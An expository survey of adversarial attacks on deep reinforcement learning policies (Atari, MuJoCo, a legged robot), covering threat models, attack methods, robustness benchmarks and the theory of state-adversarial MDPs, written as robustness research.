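# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies to adversarial perturbations, and why adversarial training built for classifiers works poorly in control

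## Policies, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Researchers have trained policies to play video games from the screen image and to make simulated robots walk. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, chosen to make the network fail. Such perturbations first drew attention in image classification, where a change too faint to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. In 2017 two groups showed that they also work against policies. The usual defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs, but it has often worked poorly for policies.

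### Decision problems and returns

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition probability p(s′|s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

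An episode is one run of the task, such as a game of Pong. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value function V^π(s) is the return that policy π can expect from state s. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

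$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent with access to Q* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

An agent's observation is the input it receives, which need not include the whole state. For example, a game-playing network receives pixels but not the contents of the console's memory. Most papers use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, which is harmless unless an adversary can change one without changing the other.

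### Three ways to learn a policy

Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn the Q-function and derive the policy from it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a convolutional network the last four frames of an Atari 2600 game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and the network returned one Q-value per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, to explore. It stores every transition in a replay memory. The algorithm draws random batches from this memory and moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Unlike a classifier's labels, these targets depend on the network's own weights and shift as it learns. The data also shift, because an agent that comes to prefer moving left will collect mostly samples from the left-hand side. Replay reduces this shift by mixing old experience with new.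 A 2015 version added a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally, and exceeded human-level scores on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a distribution over actions, and the algorithm runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For each action taken it estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better things went than a learned value function had predicted. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of data for several updates, which can push the policy too far. They therefore took the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximised the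 average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

Once ρ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further does not raise the objective any more. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy, because it scored very badly on one task.

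Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is designed for continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. DQN has to find the action with the highest Q-value at every step, which is easy with 18 joystick moves but slow when actions are continuous. Dividing each joint's range into a few settings does not help much, because an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic learns the Q-function much as DQN does, with a replay buffer and slowly moving target networks. The actor maps each state to a single action, and the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to increase the critic's estimate of the Q-value. The algorithm explores by adding noise to the actor's output. With one set of hyperparameters,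 it solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, most of them in MuJoCo, a simulator used in many later robustness experiments.

### Adversarial examples for classifiers

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples with a slow optimisation search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), where x is the image and y its label. FGSM holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss:

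$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Every pixel changes by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the adversary may make to any one pixel.

A linear score shows how so small a step can matter. Take the input of a DQN, which has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that a weighted sum of them gives the lead of one action over another. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The adversary changes each pixel by 1/255, one grey level in an 8-bit image, always in the direction that lowers the sum. The lead then falls by

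$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.1$$

and an action that was ahead by 1 is now behind. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights had magnitude 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.007, some 168 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations mainly because they behave almost linearly. Later evidence has counted against this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed many linear pieces of the network, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The sum above, which is exact for a linear score, is only a rough guide for a deep network.

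Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the core of a general account of adversarial training. They wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

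Here L is the loss and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on each image. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked batch, with the true labels unchanged. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found nearly the same loss every time. This suggests but does not prove that much worse perturbations are hard to find by following gradients.

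The early results were strong enough to shape later work in the field. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits from the MNIST dataset, which cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD attacks and kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and about 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack.

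Adversarial training had drawbacks even for classifiers. An adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. Networks trained only on FGSM with large perturbation budgets overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify well from clean images.

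### The first attacks on policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN and two relatives of PPO, TRPO and A3C. FGSM requires a correct label, and a game frame has none, so they used the action that the policy rated highest. The attack therefore pushes the policy away from that action. In many cases a perturbation budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more, and the DQN policies were generally the most fragile. The attacks also transferred, but were less effective, between policies trained on the same game with different algorithms, so the attacker did not need the target's weights.

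A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. Rounding the attacked frame to 8 bits would restore the original, so at this budget the adversary must alter the network's numerical input directly. The result is good evidence that the policies were extremely sensitive, but weaker evidence about attacks on a camera.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked an A3C policy on a single game, Pong. Uniform random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely hurt the policy, while FGSM succeeded with far smaller perturbations. They also varied the timing of the attacks, which has no counterpart in classifying single images. Attacking only every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, did little. Attacking only when the policy's value function was high, when the agent was close to scoring, took about 120 perturbations per episode and was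 very effective. A perturbation does more damage at some moments than at others, and the FGSM loss for a single frame does not measure this. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, pointed out that attacks borrowed from classifiers do not directly minimise return. Later attacks designed for policies do more damage.

### What the adversary may change

Nearly all the work on this subject shares one threat model, a statement of what the adversary can do. The policy is already trained and stays fixed. At each step, the adversary replaces the agent's observation of the true state s with ν(s), which must lie within the budget around s. The agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment responds to that action from s, which the adversary cannot change directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State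 Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model of this setting, the state-adversarial MDP. The paper illustrates it with a car that drives into a wall because a slightly wrong GPS reading makes it plan from the wrong position. A policy's clean return is what it collects with no adversary present, and its attacked return is what it collects under attack.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objected that the model assumes an adversary who has access to the policy's perception system and training details and can compute computationally demanding perturbations in real time. Few real attackers have all of that. A better argument for the model is that it covers the worst sensor error of a given size, whether or not anyone intended the error.

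Other research on robustness lets the adversary act elsewhere:

- **Actions.** Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let an adversary sometimes replace the agent's chosen action, or blend its own action into it. The agent sees correctly and acts wrongly.
- **Physical dynamics.** Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second agent to push on the body of a simulated robot, for instance on the feet of a walker. The pushes change the true state. Training of this kind has its own difficulties: the adversary can learn faster than the policy and make training unstable, as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes.
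- **An opposing player.** Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents for games between simulated humanoids. One opponent, whose job was to block a runner, never stood up and still won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid its position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The opponent won through what the runner saw, but everything the runner saw was real.

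Adversarial training became the standard defence for classifiers but did badly when researchers moved it to control. They kept the min-max recipe almost unchanged, attacking the agent's observations during training and running the usual learning algorithm on the resulting data, and expected the policy to withstand the same attacks later. Kos and Song tried this on Pong, and their retrained agents resisted FGSM even at budgets they had not met in training, but this was a preliminary test of one game against one weak attack. Over a wider range of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training usually made learning unstable and the agent worse, or else added little protection against strong attacks. Korkmaz later found that even newer, more elaborate forms of adversarial training left policies more vulnerable than ordinary training did to several natural changes in the image.

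## How the robustness of a policy is tested

A policy's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. One policy for a simulated hopping robot keeps two thirds of its return under one attack and almost none of it under another with the same perturbation budget.

### Atari games and simulated robots

The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games and gives the agent the screen image. Zhang and colleagues used four of these games in the 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial MDP. In Pong, the agent tries to bat a ball past an opponent until one side has 21 points, and the return is the point difference, from −21 to 21. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road and earns one point per crossing, and a good policy scores about 34 in the time allowed. In BankHeist, it drives a getaway car through a maze, robbing banks and dodging the police. In RoadRunner,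 it runs along a road collecting seed while a coyote chases it. The last two games score on different scales, so 1,300 is a strong score in BankHeist but a very poor one in RoadRunner.

The usual perturbation budget for Atari is 1/255 per pixel, or one grey level. At this budget, attacks reduced an ordinary DQN policy's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

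In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent receives joint angles, velocities and similar readings instead of pixels, and must move a simulated body forward.

| Task | Body | Readings | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, running like a cheetah seen from the side | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 0.15 or 0.2 |
| Humanoid | a human-like figure | 376 | 0.075 |

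Researchers rescale each reading, normally to a standard deviation of about 1, before they apply the budget, so a budget of 0.075 is roughly 7.5% of a reading's usual spread. The reward is mainly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Every task except HalfCheetah also adds a bonus for each step without a fall and ends the episode when the robot falls. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A Hopper return of 3,000 therefore means the robot kept hopping to the end, and a return below 100 usually means an early fall. A large negative return in Ant or HalfCheetah means the robot went backwards.

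Results from either family are weak evidence about real machines. The Atari emulator has no changing light or dirty lens, and MuJoCo supplies exact readings without delay. The adversary in a MuJoCo test may also shift every reading by the full budget, in any direction and at every step. Errors on a real robot are less uniform. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, noted that modern joint encoders have negligible errors, whereas a walking robot's estimate of its own orientation can be off by almost 3°.

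### The attacks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest attack adds uniform random noise within the budget and serves mainly as a control.

Testers usually attack a DQN policy with ten steps of PGD, using the policy's preferred action as the label and the Q-values as class scores. The attack counts as successful on a frame if a different action then has the highest Q-value, even if that action would do no harm.

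A policy with continuous actions has no top action to dislodge, so the attack needs another measure of harm. The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the Q-function. Let B(s) be the set of observations within the budget around the true state s. The attack looks for the observation ŝ that leads the policy to the worst action for s:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s' \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(s'))$$

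The attack starts from s and takes several gradient steps that lower Q, staying inside B(s). Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in the original version, which followed the gradient of Q(s′, π(s′)), as if the robot were in the state it was shown. The attack depends on how accurate the critic is, and PPO learns only a value function V, not a Q-function. Against PPO, testers therefore look for the observation with the lowest V(s′). But V(s′) is the value of a state the robot is not in, so an observation that lowers it need not lead to a bad action. An ordinary PPO policy for Humanoid scored 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under this one, a difference well within the noise.

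The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does without a critic. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most. PPO policies for MuJoCo usually output a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Σ, and the attack then maximises

$$(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s}))^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s}))$$

At the starting point ŝ = s, this quantity and its gradient are both zero, so the attack adds a little random noise to each step to move away from that point. The attack's weakness is that the largest change in action may not be the one that reduces reward the most. For example, a leg swinging freely can tolerate a bigger error than a foot about to land.

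The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack goes back to the critic attack but trains its own critic. The policy is fixed during testing, so the attacker can watch it run and learn its Q-function from the observed rewards. The critic minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i) \right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left( Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i) \right)^2$$

The first sum makes the critic's values consistent with the rewards. The second penalises a critic whose values jump when the action changes slightly, because the gradients of such a critic point in useless directions. The penalty often makes the attack much stronger. On Hopper, the attack cut an ordinary PPO policy's reward to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, the attack did more damage without the penalty, cutting the reward to 716, compared with 1,036 with it.

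Even with a perfect critic, the RS attack would optimize each perturbation as if it were the last, because Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then continuing without interference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption by training the adversary with reinforcement learning. For the adversary, the fixed policy and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. At each step, the adversary's network reads the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The algorithm clips s + Δ to the budget, the agent acts on the result, and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. PPO trains the adversary like any other policy. Later papers call this attack SA-RL.

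An adversary trained in this way can set up a failure many steps ahead. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the RS attack left ordinary PPO policies with small returns of 268 and 489. The learned adversary made the robots run the wrong way, which lowered the returns to −872 and −660. The adversary needs no access to the policy's weights or gradients. In theory, the best policy in the adversary's MDP is the strongest possible attack, but a network trained with PPO only approximates it.

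SA-RL has to output one number for every reading, which is manageable for Hopper's 11 but very hard for the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari input. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced PA-AD, which splits the task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides only how the agent's action distribution should shift, which in Atari takes at most 18 numbers. An "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes the distribution as far as possible in that direction. In principle, this split can still find a strongest adversary, because Sun and colleagues proved that at least one lies on the outer boundary of what the budget allows, where the right direction and the largest possible push would lead. In practice, a gradient attack may stop short of the boundary.

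Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran all six attacks on ordinary PPO policies:

| Task | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
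| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

The Hopper policy lost a third of its return under the critic attack but nearly all of it under SA-RL. Of the first four attacks, only RS did much damage to the Walker2d policy. The order from weak to strong is approximate, since MAD did more damage than RS on HalfCheetah, and SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on two tasks but less on two others. Careful researchers therefore run several attacks and report the lowest return. This is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return, because a stronger attack may exist.

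The form of the budget also determines whether an adversary gains by concentrating the perturbation on a few readings. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) criticised attacks that spread the perturbation evenly over all readings. In its example, a four-wheeled robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards. An even perturbation bent the robot's path slightly, but the same budget concentrated on readings from the front sent it into the hazards. This criticism applies where the budget limits the total size of the perturbation. In the standard MuJoCo tests, each reading has its own limit, so the adversary gains nothing by leaving some readings unchanged.

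### Scores for comparing policies

Raw returns are hard to compare between tasks, so many papers also give a relative score. Li and colleagues divide the change in return by the clean return:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{attacked} - \text{clean}}{\text{clean}} = \frac{79 - 3081}{3081} = -0.974$$

A score of 0 means the attack did no damage, and −1 means it reduced the return to zero. The score falls below −1 when the attacked return is negative, as with Ant under PA-AD, which scores −1.577. It also depends on which outcome counts as zero return in a task, so a Pong policy that falls from 21 to −21 scores −2. A poor policy can look robust because a drop from 100 to 95 is a loss of only 5%, so the clean return has to be reported with the score.

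Normalised impact avoids the problem of the zero by measuring the damage against the worst score the game allows. For a Pong policy that falls from 21 to −20.8, where the minimum is −21,

$$\text{normalised impact} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{minimum}} = \frac{21 - (-20.8)}{21 - (-21)} = 0.995$$

On this measure, 0 means no damage and 1 means the worst possible result. It suits Atari games with a known minimum score, but a task such as Ant has no obvious minimum.

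Both scores depend on the attacks that the tester tried, unlike the action certification rate, which is the share of actions in an episode that no perturbation within the budget can change. For a DQN policy, a verification program works through the network layer by layer to find a range for each action's Q-value that holds for every allowed observation. If the bottom of the preferred action's range is above the top of every other action's range, the action is certain to stay the same.

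Zhang and colleagues reported a certification rate of 1.000 in Pong for one policy trained with a defence, and this rate guarantees the policy's return as well as its actions. The same defence gave a rate of only 0.475 in RoadRunner, although a 50-step PGD attack did not lower the return there. Another of their policies had a rate of 0 in Pong and still won 21–0 under PGD. A low rate means only that the program could not prove many of the actions safe. Its ranges are often much wider than they need to be, so it can fail to certify an action that no attack could change. For most tasks there is no way to turn certified actions into a certified return, because a single changed action can alter everything that follows.

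### Why papers report the median of many runs

In deep reinforcement learning, the same code and settings can produce a much better or worse policy with a different random seed, and two policies with similar clean returns can differ in robustness. A single trained policy is therefore weak evidence about a training method. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of PPO policy at least 15 times and reported DDPG results as the median of 11 runs. Li and colleagues used 17 runs. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used 21 runs, attacked every trained policy, and reported the one with median robustness.

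Reporting the median training run prevents authors from choosing their luckiest one, and a single failed run affects the median less than it would an average. But the median doesn't show how bad the worst runs are, which matters to anyone who plans to train only one policy. The "±" figures in these papers can also mislead, because they usually give the spread over 50 episodes of one policy, not the variation between training runs.

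Adversaries also vary, because researchers train and tune them differently. The 2021 paper tested each policy against hundreds of adversaries and kept the lowest result. On Hopper, with a budget of 0.075, its ordinary PPO policy still earned a return of 636 under the learned attack. The policy in Li and colleagues' test earned 79, although the two policies had similar clean returns. The policies may have differed, or one group may have trained its adversary more successfully. Either way, an attacked return from one paper is a poor baseline for another, and a fair comparison requires attacking all the policies again with the same tools.

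### Newer test suites

Several groups have tried to standardise these tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a single modular benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a library that can combine any policy with any attack and any observation filter. They ran 192 combinations on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway (Highway), for 115,200 episodes in total. Their main score is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for the unattacked policy, so 1 means no loss of return.

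Some of the filters lowered scores more than the attacks did. On LunarLander, FGSM lowered a DQN policy's score to 0.793, while a detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones lowered it to −2.018. Averaging the last three observations worked better and raised one policy's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752.

Other results from RoAd-RL show how a standard score can be misleading. PPO policies on LunarLander scored up to 1.47 under attack, apparently better than with no attack. The policy was poor to begin with, and small perturbations sometimes improved it by accident. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter, which suggests that the policy barely responds to its input rather than that it is robust. FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the DQN policy on LunarLander, although PGD is normally the stronger attack, possibly because this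 version of PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each and so often stops short of the full budget. The suite does not yet include learned adversaries, so its scores probably overstate the policies' robustness.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use a world model, a learned model of how the environment changes. Such an agent compresses each image into an internal state, carries that state forward from frame to frame, and uses it to choose actions. The benchmark covers four agents related to Dreamer on 20 image-based robot-arm and movement tasks. Its five attack targets are the action distribution, the randomness of that distribution, the predicted value, the internal state, and the agreement between what the model predicted and what the agent then saw.

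Lowering the predicted value was the strongest attack in 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, and making the actions more random was the strongest in 28. Shifting the action distribution, the attack most similar to MAD, was the strongest in only 12. A similar value attack does poorly against PPO. It probably works better against Dreamer because Dreamer's actor and critic take the same internal state as input, so an image that lowers the critic's value estimate also misleads the actor. The PPO policies in the earlier tests used separate networks for the actor and critic.

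Attacking the first half of an episode usually did more damage than attacking the second half. An early error can persist in the internal state after the attack stops, but it also has more of the episode left in which to reduce the reward, and the test does not separate these effects. Attacking every second frame still did substantial damage, but attacking every fourth did little, apparently because the clean frames in between corrected the internal state.

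### Attacks on a walking robot

Shi and colleagues brought these tests closer to hardware with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They began in simulation with a simple walking policy and pushes of up to 100 newtons. Four standard tests, which push the robot at random, never made it fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same maximum force made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make it fall using joysticks, and three succeeded.

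The next attack targeted a much stronger policy, which had controlled robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest held underground. The adversary could change the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3° and its speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second. The two changes together, but neither alone, made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. In the real test, an early stop protected the robot from the fall. The robot stayed up when orientation errors were limited to 2°.

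The study differs from the usual MuJoCo tests in two ways. The researchers rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall, because an adversary that only minimised the policy's reward made the robot walk badly without falling. The outcome with the lowest return is therefore not always the most dangerous. They also limited how fast the perturbations could change and favoured smooth ones, because learned attacks otherwise tend to jump between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

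The 3° limit is realistic, because the robot's estimator made errors of almost that size on a flat indoor floor. The sequence of errors is less realistic, because the adversary chose it to do harm and timed it to coincide with bad commands. The experiment shows that errors of an ordinary size can make a well-tested robot fall, but it does not measure how often this would happen by chance.

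## The best policy when observations are attacked

Attacks show how badly a given policy can do, but not what a defence should aim for. In an ordinary MDP the target is clear, because some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. When an adversary controls what the agent sees, there may be no such policy. One group concluded from this that robustness and high return can conflict, while another argued that in most real tasks the policy that is best without an attack is also the most robust, but training fails to find it.

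### The state-adversarial MDP

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show in place of each state s. The adversary's choice ν(s) from this set depends only on the current state and does not change over time.

The attacked value of a policy π is the return it can expect from s with the adversary in place:

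$$V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t))\right]$$

For a fixed policy, one adversary gives the lowest value from every state at once. The values under this strongest adversary satisfy a Bellman equation of their own:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

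The action probabilities depend on the false observation ŝ, and everything after the action depends on the true state s. The usual equation has a maximum over actions because the agent chooses them. Here only the adversary makes a choice, so the equation has a minimum over observations instead.

When a problem has few enough states to list, this equation is easy to solve by iteration. The method starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, computes the right-hand side for each state, and repeats with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size. Randomizing its choice of observations would not help the adversary, because its task is an ordinary MDP, and every ordinary MDP of this kind has a deterministic best policy.

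A partially observable MDP also separates what the agent sees from the true state, but it doesn't cover this case because each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. For example, a GPS receiver might be five metres out one time in ten, and an agent that knows this can work out where it probably is. An SA-MDP has no such fixed probabilities, because the adversary picks the observations knowing the agent's policy. If the agent changes its policy to cope with one pattern of false readings, the strongest adversary switches to another.

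### A problem with three states

A defence would ideally find an optimal robust policy, one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state when each policy faces its own strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues used a tiny example to show that such a policy does not always exist.

The example has three states and two actions, stay and move on. Moving on leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

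Without an adversary, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which earns 100 from any starting state. Now suppose an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so it stays. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so it moves on. Both actions earn nothing, so the same policy is now worth zero from every state.

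A policy that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move does much better. The adversary cannot influence it because its choices don't depend on what it sees, and it earns half a point per step on average. Two of the eight deterministic policies also ignore what they see. The other six stay when they see some states and move when they see others, and the adversary can reduce the reward of all six to zero.

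| Policy under the strongest attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues used these values to prove two theorems. One is that in an SA-MDP, there can be a randomized policy that no deterministic policy matches from every state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Here, always moving on does worse than the coin-flip policy from every state, and always staying does worse from state 1.

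They also proved that an optimal robust policy does not always exist, even among randomized policies. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent has to stay at every step no matter what the adversary shows it, so its policy must be to always stay. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-flip policy earns 50. Intermediate policies still trade reward from one state for reward from another. One that moves on at random one step in ten, whatever it sees, earns about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states. This is better than the coin-flip policy from all three, but a third less than always staying earns from state 2.

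The result shows only that a single policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. If the starting state is known, or drawn with known probabilities, a finite problem like this one does have a best policy for that start. Simulated robots in MuJoCo begin each episode in nearly the same pose, so the lack of a policy that is best from every state matters less there than the low value of the ordinary policy.

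Zhang and colleagues suggested that later work could change the definition of optimality or let policies use their history. In the three-state problem, history helps a great deal if the agent can see its own rewards. It can stay once and, if it gets a reward, keep staying. If it gets none, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then keeps staying. This strategy earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from either of the others, without using the observations. Still, no policy is best from every state, because a policy that moves first would earn 100 from state 1. Few deployed agents receive their rewards while running, but a robot's earlier readings can also reveal a false one.

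The paper's remaining theorem bounds the damage from an attack in terms of how much the policy's action probabilities vary within B(s). This bound became the basis for training penalties that favour smooth policies.

### The ordinary optimum as the robust one

The adversary in the three-state problem can make one state look exactly like another that requires the opposite action. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied that a small perturbation almost never does this. When an attack on a Pong frame makes a network move its paddle the wrong way, the frame still shows the ball in the same place, so the right move has not changed. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restated the argument more generally and applied it to PPO.

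The argument starts from the true optimal Q-function, Q\*, and not from anything a network has learned. Let a\*(s) be the best action in state s according to Q\*, or the set of best actions if several tie. For each state, the argument collects the allowed observations that call for the same choice:

$$B^*(s) = \{\, \hat{s}\in B(s) \;:\; a^*(\hat{s}) = a^*(s) \,\}$$

A state is exceptional if B\*(s) is smaller than B(s), meaning that some allowed perturbation leads to a state with a different best action. Li and colleagues proved that every exceptional state lies within the budget ε of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a jump, where Q\* changes abruptly and the best action changes with it. This is because, on the way to a state where another action is best, the original action's lead must either shrink to zero or jump from positive to negative. Li and colleagues also argued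 that ties and jumps are so rare in complex tasks that exceptional states take up almost no volume, roughly ε^d in a state space with d dimensions.

The 2024 paper assumed that no state is exceptional. The 2025 paper instead restricted the adversary to showing only observations from B\*(s), and the resulting problem is called the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP).

The adversary can only show observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state, so the ordinary optimal policy acts as it would with no attack. No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without one, so this deterministic policy is also an optimal robust policy. In the three-state problem, the restricted adversary could swap states 2 and 3, where the best action is to stay, but it could not disguise state 1, so the ordinary policy would still earn 100.

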